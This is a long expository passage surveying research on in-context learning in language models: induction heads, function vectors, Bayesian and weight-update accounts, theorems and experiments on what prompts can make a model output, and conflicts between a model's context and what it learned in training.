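The best-understood attention heads are induction heads. Elhage's team found them in models with two attention layers, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied them more widely in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more probable as the next word because "sat" followed "cat" earlier.

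Two heads in different layers do this together. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at "sat" also records that "cat" came before. In a later layer, the query at the second "cat" matches keys that carry this record, so the later head puts most of its attention weight on "sat" and raises that token's score.

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. The sequence almost certainly never occurred in the training data, so a model can't predict the repeat from common phrases it has learned. Instead, it copies tokens from the context, using a rule learned in training that what followed a token last time will probably follow it again. Models presumably learn this rule because real text repeats itself so often. The rule can also make predictions worse. In the opening paragraph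 of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter", and models became worse at predicting that first "Potter" once they had induction heads.

Olsson's team examined 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which shows how much the extra context helps. Early in training, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At a difference of 0.4, the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability at position 500 that it gets at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. Single-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never showed the jump.

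To test whether induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, the team changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which makes induction possible with one layer. One-layer models then showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier than before. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads after training took away almost all the in-context learning. The team did not run this removal test on their largest models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) confirmed the link in small transformers that had to find the right label among examples in the context. Their loss fell suddenly to almost zero when induction heads formed.

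*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) provided evidence from larger models. In Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, blocking only the look-back pattern in 1% of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads. This suggests that the heads contribute through that pattern rather than through something else they do. It is less certain that they are the main way a model learns a task from examples, because a second mechanism involves some of the same heads.

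### A task carried by a vector

Suppose a prompt gives ten pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and then a new word. The answer isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it. It has to work out what the pairs have in common and apply that to the new word. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a few attention heads carry a compact summary of the task, and that inserting this summary while the model processes a different prompt makes the model perform the task there too.

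"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" reports an experiment on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The researchers gave the model prompts containing worked examples of a task and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the pairs no longer showed a consistent task. On these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the original prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Ten of GPT-J's 448 heads had especially large effects across many tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs for that task.

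The researchers then gave the model a single word with no examples and added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. These tests used only words that the model got right when it had ten examples, so in GPT-J the vector recovered a little over half of what the examples had achieved. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence about what a given word means, it produced the word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

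A function vector represents the task rather than the answers. One of the six tasks was to name a country's capital, and the same vector worked for every country. Adding a vector in the late layers had little effect, which suggests that it works by triggering computation in the layers that follow. So the examples in the prompt determine that the model names a capital, and the name itself comes from the weights.

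Schlangen left open whether a prompt retrieves a function already in the model or creates one on the spot. Retrieval seems the better description for translating a word or putting a verb in the past tense. But Todd's team also had some success adding function vectors together to make the model perform a combination of tasks. A context might likewise assemble a procedure from parts that training never joined. The tasks in these experiments were simple, mostly with answers of a word or two, so we can infer little from them about how a long set of instructions works.

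Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They tested twelve models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights, and removed heads by replacing their output with an average. Removing either kind made the models worse at learning tasks from ten examples. But heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other, so the researchers repeated the test, keeping the strongest function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads then did about as little damage as removing heads at random, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still did a lot.

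Yin and Steinhardt think the earlier studies reached a different conclusion mainly because of what they measured. Olsson's team measured how much additional text helps with prediction in general, and on that measure induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Function-vector heads mattered more for learning a task from examples. Their criticism also applies to the experiments on Llama-3-8B, which did not separate the two kinds of heads. Blocking only the look-back pattern doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the block may have disabled some function-vector heads too. Todd and colleagues report that these heads put most of their attention weight on the answers in the examples, which looks much like induction.

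One of these mechanisms may develop from the other during training. In the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and the researchers saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that copying is a step toward the more abstract skill, but this remains a conjecture. A head's response to examples does clearly depend on how far training has got, so the same ten pairs of opposites would have different effects inside the same network at step 1,000 and at step 143,000.

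### The context as evidence

Heads and vectors explain parts of the computation. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the computation as a whole uses the context as evidence about what kind of document the model has been given, and predicts accordingly.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" gives the example of a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although "a physicist" would be just as true. Training data contain many biographies, which often go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer from the first sentences what kind of text it is processing. The same ability lets it infer from the two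 examples in the prompt that a nationality should come next.

Write k for a kind of document, or in the paper's term a concept. The probability of an output y after a context c is then an average over all the kinds:

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_k p(y \mid c, k)\; p(k \mid c), \qquad p(k \mid c) \propto p(c \mid k)\; p(k)$$

The second part is Bayes' rule. The prior, p(k), is how common each kind of document was in training. The likelihood, p(c | k), is how well the context fits that kind. Multiplying the two and rescaling so the results add up to 1 gives the probability of each kind once the model has read the context.

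For example, suppose that 1% of documents mention people in order to state their nationality, and that a line like "Albert Einstein was German" is ten times as probable in those documents as in others. One such line raises the probability of that kind from 1% to about 9%, a second to 50% and a third to 91%. If only one document in ten thousand were of that kind, it would take four lines to reach 50%. (The numbers are mine to the extent that Xie's team give none.)

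On this account, training determines which kinds of document the model can recognise, what each is like and how common it is, while the context determines which of them becomes probable. The two contributions are multiplied, so the result can't be split into a percentage due to each. A kind of document with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the context contains, and Xie and colleagues have to assume that the prior gives the task in the prompt some probability. Later work uses this assumption to derive limits on prompting.

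A prompt made of examples is an odd document, because biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to the next person's name. Xie's team proved that the inference can still succeed. The model's best guess approaches the right one as the number of examples grows, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the awkward joins between examples take away. The team then built a small artificial dataset in which every document followed a hidden concept. Transformers trained on it learned from examples in the context, and so did LSTMs, an older kind of network that worked without attention. The ability largely disappeared when the researchers removed the concepts from the data, which showed that the structure of the training data was crucial.

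The proof makes the strong assumptions that the model matches the training distribution exactly and that simple random processes generate the text. Chatbots fit this description less well than GPT-3 did, since post-training with rewards moves a model away from predicting documents. The theory also doesn't explain some of Xie's own results. Larger models learned better from the context than smaller ones even when their pre-training loss was the same, but the theory covers only the distribution of the data. This result also counts against Betker, at least on a small scale, since models with the same data and the same loss used the same prompt differently. The order of the examples also affected accuracy, although it would make no difference to someone who treated them as independent pieces of evidence.

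Other objections concern what counts as learning, and *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reviews the dispute. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that giving the examples random labels reduced performance surprisingly little, which suggests that examples mostly help a model recognise a task it already knows. This fits the Bayesian account, which also treats the examples' wording and format as evidence. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models do begin to learn from switched labels. Raventós and colleagues trained models on regression problems, which require inferring a numerical rule from examples. When the training tasks were diverse enough, the models developed a form of in-context learning that the researchers describe as non-Bayesian.

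A defender could reply, perhaps correctly, that a large model has given some small prior probability to documents with switched labels and to many other rules. But a theory is hard to test if its defenders can add a suitable kind of document after each surprising result. The account is most informative when researchers specify the kinds of document and their priors in advance, as Xie's team did with their artificial data. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes several attempts to relax the original assumptions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the approach to large models. It uses one Bayesian model for both examples in the context and steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's internal state, much as Todd's team did.

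### The context as a change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues prove that giving a transformer block a context has the same effect on its output as changing its weights in a particular way. This gives a precise meaning to the idea that a prompt reprograms a model.

Take a block made of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, and leave out the residual stream for now. Let x be the token at which the model makes its prediction. Write A(c, x) for the output of attention at that token when the context c comes before it, and A(x) for the output when x stands alone. The difference, ΔA = A(c, x) − A(x), is everything that the context contributes through attention. The feed-forward layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W. With the context, the result is

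$$W A(c,x) = W A(x) + W \Delta A$$

The aim is to find a change ΔW that gives the same result without the context, so that (W + ΔW)A(x) equals W A(x) + WΔA. Subtracting W A(x) from both sides leaves ΔW A(x) = WΔA. One solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W \Delta A)\, A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^{2}}$$

Multiplying both sides by A(x) verifies the equation. On the right, A(x)ᵀA(x) is the squared length of A(x), which cancels the denominator and leaves WΔA. Everything after the block's first matrix multiplication is the same in both cases, so the block's output is the same too. The change has rank one, meaning that every row of ΔW is a multiple of A(x)ᵀ. Many other changes would work, but Dherin and colleagues show that this one is the smallest, as measured by the sum of its squared entries.

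Suppose W = (2, 1), with A(x) = (1, 0) without the context and A(c, x) = (1, 1) with it. The first step of the feed-forward layer gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 with the context and 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 without it. The context adds ΔA = (0, 1), so WΔA = 1. Since A(x) has length 1, ΔW = 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0). The altered weights are W + ΔW = (3, 1), and applying them to A(x) gives 3, the same result as the original weights gave with the context.

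In a real transformer, the output of attention also bypasses the feed-forward layer through the residual stream. Matching this part requires a second change, adding a fixed vector at the end of the block. Dherin's team compare this vector to a function vector, which is also added to the residual stream.

The original result covered the last token, and its version with a residual stream didn't quite match the standard design. In December 2025, Innocenti and Achour extended it to every position in the text, to every block and to the normalisation steps that rescale vectors between layers, in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. If f is the full input to the feed-forward layer without the context and gᵢ is the input at position i with it, the change is

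$$\Delta W_i = \frac{W (g_i - f)\, f^{\top}}{\lVert f \rVert^{2}}$$

This has the same form as before, with a different ΔW for each position. The two computations agreed closely in a test on a five-layer transformer that solved small regression problems.

In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) had meanwhile adapted the result to the designs of current open models, including Llama, Google's Gemma and models that send each token through only some of their feed-forward layers. To test it on language, they asked one copy of Gemma 3 to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They gave another copy no context and instead altered its weights, recalculating them for every token. At high numerical precision, the two copies chose the same token every time. At the lower precision common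 in practice, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%. Since the equivalence is a theorem, the experiment mainly shows that it holds despite rounding errors.

Prompting differs from training because ΔW depends on x, so the equivalence holds for one position at a time, whereas a step of training leaves one set of weights for all later tokens. In the example above, take another token x′ with A(x′) = (0, 1) and A(c, x′) = (1, 1). With the context, the result is again 3. The weights altered for x, (3, 1), give only 1 when applied to (0, 1), the same as the original weights. Dherin and colleagues did find a single change that approximates the effect of a context on many tokens, but they tested it on a one-layer model that solved regression problems.

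The model also never computes or stores ΔW. Dherin's team call the change implicit because it belongs to an imaginary computation with the same output as the real one. To calculate ΔW, Goldwaser's team first had to run the model with the full context and record what each layer produced, so they could not have obtained the altered weights without having the model process the prompt. They add that the equivalence doesn't show that a transformer carries out any such learning procedure when it runs.

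Dherin and colleagues also show that adding tokens to the context one by one produces a series of implicit changes that looks like gradient descent, the procedure used in training. They concede that the resemblance is partly algebraic, since any series of additions can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen loss. The loss here changes with every token and need not favor correct answers. Their experiment with regression problems is better evidence. The implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from real fine-tuning on the same examples, and reduced the error at a similar rate. Nobody has shown this similarity in a large language model following ordinary instructions.

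The formula also contains W, and A depends on the query, key and value matrices. Training set all of these, so it fixed the rule that turns a context into a weight change. The theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights, where a context is still equivalent to a rank-one change but the output is noise. The equivalence therefore can't by itself explain why examples in a prompt help. The explanation has to include what training did to the matrices.

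## What a prompt can and cannot make a model say

A context can have the same effect at one position as a change to the weights, but that doesn't mean a prompt could achieve everything retraining could. Much of the apparent disagreement between published results on this question arises because they cover different outputs, prompts and weights. One team found a short prompt for 97% of the tokens it wanted models to produce, while another concluded that models are seldom controllable on simple tasks. One proof shows that a single transformer can compute anything computable with the right prompt, and another shows that some tasks are impossible whatever the prompt.

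### Reachable from one starting text, or from all of them

Users rarely write the whole context. A system prompt, a document or an earlier conversation is usually there already. Call this fixed part x, the starting text, and call the part that somebody is free to choose u. If the model always picks its most probable token, each context leads to exactly one output, and the reachable set needs no probability threshold:

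$$R(x) = \{\, y : \text{some allowed } u \text{ leads the model from } x \text{ to } y \,\}$$

A model is controllable on a set of outputs if R(x) contains all of them for every starting text x. Both terms come from control theory, the branch of engineering used to design autopilots and cruise control.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, illustrate controllability with a conversation that can open in four ways, after which the user asks for a sentence of between one and ten words. Suppose that these are the lengths the user can actually get (the details are invented):

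| Opening | Reachable lengths |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | 3, 5, 8 |
| Hi | 2, 3, 5 |
| Hello | 2, 3, 8 |
| Hey | 2, 5, 8 |

The model can reach each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from three of the four openings, but none from all four, so it isn't controllable on any length. Because a single awkward opening can rule out an output, Cheng's team use a looser definition that counts outputs reachable from most starting texts. If three openings out of four are enough, all four lengths count.

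### Steering one token

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of language models in these terms and tested three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a target token for each. They then searched for up to ten tokens to put before the passage that would make the target the model's most probable next token.

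When the target was the token that really came next, the search succeeded for more than 97% of 5,000 passages. These targets were fairly easy, since a good model often gives the real next token a high probability anyway. For targets among the model's 75 most probable tokens, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. The hardest test drew targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, including the least probable tokens, and the search reached 46% of them with Falcon-7b.

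Adding four or fewer tokens to the prompt made some of the least probable tokens the most probable. Among the target tokens for which the search found a prompt that worked, a token's original rank had little to do with how long that prompt had to be. An output's low probability under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't be made to produce it.

Algorithms found these prompts, using the model's gradients for the longer ones, and the prompts didn't have to make sense. The results show that suitable prompts exist, not that a user would think of them. A better search might also have found prompts for some of the 54% of targets that this one missed. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether a suitable prompt of reasonable length exists is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every problem in this class quickly,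 so failed searches will often be inconclusive.

Bhargava's team also prove that some outputs of a single attention layer are out of reach. The layer's output is a weighted average, to which the starting text contributes. Take the output that the starting text would give alone, and let e be the part of it that points away from the desired output. No prompt of k tokens can cancel this part if

$$\lVert e \rVert > k\,\gamma$$

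where γ depends on the layer's weights, the starting text and the largest vector that a token may have. A longer prompt can correct a larger mismatch, in proportion to its length. The theorem covers one layer, so it doesn't tell us which sentences a whole model can't produce.

### From one token to a whole answer

Bhargava's experiments all targeted a single token. A whole answer is much harder to control because long answers far outnumber short prompts. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, or 2¹⁶, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible ten-token prompts, or 2¹⁴⁴ for each one-token target. But there are 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. If the model always picks its most probable token, each prompt produces one answer, so ten-token prompts can reach at most 2¹⁶⁰ of those answers from a given starting text. Yu and colleagues use the same kind of count to prove that, for any transformer and any question,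 some sufficiently long answer remains improbable under every prompt much shorter than the answer.

Nearly all of those 2¹⁶⁰⁰ sequences are gibberish. "Write a limerick about a goblin" is a short prompt, and it gets a complete limerick because the weights supply the rhyme scheme and most of the words. But the user can't choose exactly which limerick the model writes with so few words. To get one exact text, the user has to supply roughly the information that the model couldn't have predicted. In the extreme case, the user pastes in the text and asks the model to repeat it.

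A single prompt also has to work at every step of the answer. In Bhargava's experiments each target had its own prompt, so the 97% result doesn't show that one prompt can produce a whole sentence. Yu and colleagues prove that a short prompt's average effect on the loss shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. With fixed weights, attention scores have an upper limit, and the few prompt tokens have to share attention with more and more answer tokens.

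This theorem compares the probability of the same answer with and without the prompt, and at each step the earlier part of that answer is already in the context. When a model generates its own answer, the prompt affects the opening, which then affects what follows. After the first line of a limerick, for example, the model can continue the form with little help from the prompt. A short prompt can therefore determine which of several likely long answers appears, even though its direct effect on the last lines is small.

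A prompt can also be too long. Yu's team prove that if the prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model gives practically the same answer to any two questions with the same length and last token. They recommend keeping the prompt's length roughly in proportion to the answer's. Their theorems describe what happens as lengths grow without limit, and their experiments are small demonstrations, so neither shows how long a prompt must be to cause this in a commercial model.

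### What sampling can certify

People usually want an answer that is short, polite or formal, rather than one exact sequence of tokens. *GenCtrl* therefore measures a property of the whole output. It draws prompts at random from a chosen collection, rather than searching for the best prompt, and records which values of the property the outputs have.

To see how this can give a guarantee, divide the possible values into N bins, such as ten levels of formality. Suppose that a random prompt has at least a probability p of landing in a certain bin. The chance that m independent prompts all miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping this below a chosen risk δ requires

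$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta / N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

At least N samples are also required. With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 104 prompts are enough. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works. To estimate controllability, the researchers repeat the sampling from many random starting texts and keep only the bins reached every time. A bin that more than a tenth of starting texts fail to reach has less than a 0.3% chance of being kept after 57 rounds.

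In the main language experiment, Cheng's team asked three small instruction-tuned models to write stories with a given formality between 0 and 1. A separate network scored each story. If the score didn't match the request, the model received an automatic reply with the requested score, the actual score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Each conversation began with an opener written by another model and lasted five turns.

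Without examples in the first request, none of the models became fully controllable, and all leaned towards formal writing. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) revisits this result and reports that Google's Gemma3-4B covered barely half the range after five turns. When the first request included five examples, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't.

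Amo Alonso and Pavone say that "no admissible sequence of interventions" can push Gemma's output into the missing half. This is too strong unless "admissible" means the particular requests and replies in the experiment. With five examples in the prompt, the same model reached the missing half, so it was out of reach for only one style of prompting. Even within one style, the guarantee doesn't cover outputs that random prompts produce with a probability below p, and an unusual prompt might still produce them. *GenCtrl* itself is clearer, warning that its guarantees don't transfer to a different collection of prompts or starting texts.

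A model that can produce every level of formality may still miss the level requested. The researchers tested versions of Qwen with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, without examples. Larger versions covered more of the formality range, but even the largest missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so this was only modestly better than chance. With five examples and five turns, Qwen3-4B did much better, with a median error of 0.09. The replies often made a model overshoot, from too informal to too formal.

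Cheng and colleagues conclude that models are seldom controllable on simple tasks, but their results vary widely. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect when asked for an even or odd number, or for a string of a given length, but did worse on average word length. Some of the failures behind the general conclusion come from image generators, which had trouble with the number and position of objects. A number like 0.3 is also an odd way to ask for informal writing, and a user who described the style in words might get better results. Since coverage rose with model size, the results for models with 3 or 4 billion weights may not hold for much larger ones.

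Bhargava's and Cheng's findings are therefore compatible. An algorithm with access to the weights can usually find a prompt that makes the model produce a likely token after a given passage, but a plainly worded request may still fail to give a whole story the requested property, depending on what came before it.

### One transformer that can run any program

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove the broadest result in favour of prompts. They construct a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. A function is computable if a program could work out its value for every input, given unlimited time and memory.

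The prompt in their proof is a program for a very simple machine, which has two tapes of cells that each contain 0 or 1. An instruction can move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the digit in the current cell, or stop. Five instructions are enough to flip a digit:

0. If the cell holds 1, go to instruction 3.
1. Write 1.
2. If the cell holds 1, go to instruction 4.
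3. Write 0.
4. Stop.

The transformer's weights contain the rules for executing such instructions. The transformer writes a record of each step as output tokens and uses attention to work out from that record what the tapes now contain. The same weights run every program, much as a computer's processor does. This method is also efficient, because a function that takes t steps on an ordinary multi-tape machine needs at most about t log t written steps.

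Qiu's team set these weights by hand rather than by training. The model's attention heads use "hardmax", which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token, or splits it equally in a tie. The arithmetic is exact, and the model can write as many steps as it needs. Trained chatbots can follow a short program in a prompt, so training evidently produces some of this ability, but the theorem doesn't show how much.

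Hsu and Lai (2026) go further in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proving that a suitable prompt can make a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate any function in a broad class of reasonably smooth ones. Their prompts are soft prompts, vectors fed directly into the model that needn't correspond to any words. The prompt makes the layer act like a classical statistical method that predicts a value by averaging known values nearby, with more weight on closer points. Attention already computes a weighted average, so the researchers only have to find vectors that give the right weights.

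Hsu and Lai conclude that pre-training is optional in this mathematical sense. But the prompt then has to contain everything that training would have supplied, so whoever writes it must already know the function. Greater accuracy also requires a longer prompt or larger vectors, and someone typing words into a chatbot can't supply arbitrary vectors.

### What a prefix leaves unchanged

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove a limit that applies even to soft prompts. It follows from the softmax formula. Suppose an attention head compares a query with several content tokens, and let sⱼ be the score of token j. Without a prefix, the token's attention weight is aⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(s) over the content. A prefix adds its own terms, with sum P, to the denominator:

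$$a_j' = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z + P} = (1-\lambda)\,a_j, \qquad \lambda = \frac{P}{Z+P}$$

The prefix takes a share λ of the attention and reduces all the content weights by the same factor. In the earlier example, adding "hospital" cut the weights on "Mary" and "a" from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.24 and 0.09, but "Mary" still got about 2.7 times as much attention as "a". No prefix could make "a" outweigh "Mary" in that layer. The head's new output is a mixture of its old output and the prefix's contribution.

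Retraining can change W_Q and W_K, and with them the order. Petrov and colleagues therefore conclude that prompts and prefixes can't teach a model tasks that need new attention patterns, though they can bring out skills it already has. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related limit for a one-layer transformer. It describes a set of examples, two of which share a token, that no soft prompt can make the model learn.

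It is less clear how much this limits a deep model. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the ratios stay fixed only when the rest of the layer's input does. A prefix in a lower layer changes the vectors that reach higher layers, which changes the queries and keys there, and therefore the ratios. In experiments on whole language models, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes altered attention patterns considerably, and that longer prefixes altered them more. Prefix-tuning still performed badly in these tests, so fixed attention patterns are probably not the main reason for its weakness.

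### Tasks that need a change of weights

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) derive limits on prompting from the Bayesian account, in which a prompt is evidence about which training task the model now faces. If a network predicts this way, a prompt can only change the probabilities it assigns to possibilities learned in training. They derive criteria for when a prompt can make such a network perform a new task as well as possible, and show that some tasks require changing the weights. Experiments with small transformers and LSTMs support the theory.

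A calculation with coins shows how this can happen. Suppose a network was trained on flips of many coins, whose chances of landing heads were spread evenly between 0 and 1. After h heads and t tails, its best prediction for another head is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). A new task uses only two kinds of coin, equally common, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. After one head, the network without a prompt gives a 67% chance of another, close to the correct 68%. After ten heads in a row, it gives 92%, when the correct prediction is 80%.

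A prompt of extra flips could make the network's predictions more cautious. The prompt needs equal numbers of heads and tails because the task treats them alike. Two of each lower the prediction after ten heads to 81%, which is nearly right, but they also lower the prediction after one head, to 57%. Retraining on the two coins can get both predictions right, but no number of extra flips can, because they don't give the network the information that only two kinds of coin exist.

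A chatbot has an advantage over this network because a user can describe the two coins in words. A chatbot's training covers so many kinds of text that it is hard to say which tasks fall outside it. The theory is therefore most useful for networks whose training tasks are known exactly, and nobody can yet use it to list what a commercial model will never do.

These limits don't contradict Qiu's theorem. Qiu's team choose weights that suit prompting and then find a prompt for each function, while Genewein's team start from weights that training has already fixed for some other purpose. Similarly, a computer that runs any program can exist even though no sequence of keys will make a pocket calculator play chess. Petrov's limit doesn't stop Qiu's transformer from running new programs either, because its attention heads already have the patterns needed to follow instructions, and a new program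 doesn't require new ones.

Yu and colleagues also compare their negative results with these proofs. Their results apply to prompts of limited length made of real tokens, and to ordinary softmax attention, in which each token's share of attention shrinks as the text grows. Hsu and Lai use soft prompts, which are not restricted to real tokens, and Qiu uses hardmax heads, which can pick out one instruction however long the text becomes.

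### Does post-training narrow what prompts can do?

Post-training makes models much better at following plain instructions, so in one sense it gives prompts more power. But *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found that it can also weaken in-context steerability, which is a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt something it couldn't have known, such as how a particular person tends to answer surveys. The paper distinguishes this from using examples to bring out a skill or fact the model already has, such as how to translate.

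Researchers built a collection of more than 90 tasks to test how well a model adapts to examples in its prompt. Some tasks ask the model to predict one person's opinions from that person's earlier answers, and others ask it to continue a series of random draws from an unknown distribution. The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, with 8 to 14 billion weights, and used whichever of three prompt formats worked best for each tuned model. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training optimizes. On ordinary tests of ability, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in 2, so the models hadn't become worse at using examples in general.

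Instruction tuning mostly damages the models' probabilities. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after tuning, but its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the geometric mean of the probability it gave to each person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. When the tuned model's first choice was wrong, it had usually given the right answer very little probability.

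Sorensen's team suggest that instruction tuning may give models strong tendencies that a few examples can't overcome, or that it may concentrate too much on tasks with a single correct answer, but they haven't tested either explanation. Their results also don't show that the tuned models' reachable sets are smaller, because the team used fixed prompts and didn't search for better ones. Cheng's team tested only instruction-tuned language models, so their experiments can't show whether post-training caused the bias towards formal writing.

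Further training doesn't necessarily make a model less steerable. Sorensen and colleagues trained the base models on sequences each containing a description of a task and several outputs from the same source, in random order. The training penalised errors only on the outputs, so the models had to use the description and earlier outputs to predict the later ones. On new tasks from other sources, these models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other, though accuracy usually stayed the same.

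However, the method starts from a base model and doesn't produce a chat assistant. It shows that developers can preserve or improve steerability by training for it, but not that they can restore steerability to an existing chatbot without losing some of what instruction tuning added.

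## When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

Searching for the best prompt shows what a model can be made to write, but most users just ask a question. What the model learned in training may then conflict with its context, because a fact has changed since training or because a web page in the context is wrong. Researchers create such conflicts on purpose to test whether the model's answer matches the context or its parametric knowledge, which is what it can say from its weights alone.

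### Asking the same question twice

In the basic experiment, researchers first ask the model a question on its own, such as "What is the capital of France?" If it answers "Paris", they add a sentence that contradicts this to the prompt, such as "The capital of France is London", and ask again. If the model still answers "Paris", they count it as following its training, and if it answers "London", as following the prompt. "Lyon" or a refusal counts as neither. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of facts.

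Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used a version of this in which every question came with a passage containing the answer. They kept the questions that a model got right, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one passage, the United States now declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answered that it had fought Germany. They summarised the results in a memorization ratio:

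$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s the share on which it gives the substitute. If 100 questions bring 30 original answers, 50 substitutes and 20 others, the ratio is 30/80, or 37.5%. The 20 others drop out, although they can be an effect of the conflict too. When a passage claimed that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", one model replied "the oiled bird", which neither source supports. (It means "the crazy chicken".)

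Even a win for the context depends on training, so the experiment compares two things that the same weights can do.

### How far a context moves an answer

Counting wins misses smaller effects. A sentence that lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.99 to 0.6 has done a lot, even though "Paris" still comes out on top. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore measure the change in the whole distribution of answers. For a context c and a question q about a particular person, place or thing, the persuasion score is

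$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\, \log \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers a. The term p(a | q) is the answer's average probability over all the contexts in the test. A context that leaves the answers at this average scores 0, and the score rises as the context moves them further away. The susceptibility of a question is its average persuasion score, with each context weighted by its probability:

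$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\, \psi(c, q)$$

Persuasion describes one context, and susceptibility describes how easily contexts in general can change the answer to one question.

Suppose there are only two contexts, equally likely: a blank one and one that says the capital is London. For a little-known country, the blank context gives the true capital a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1, and the false sentence reverses these numbers. The average is 0.5 for each. Both contexts then have a persuasion score of 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), which is about 0.37 with natural logarithms, so the susceptibility is 0.37 as well. For France, suppose that the false sentence only lowers "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.7. The susceptibility is then about 0.03. (All these probabilities are invented.)

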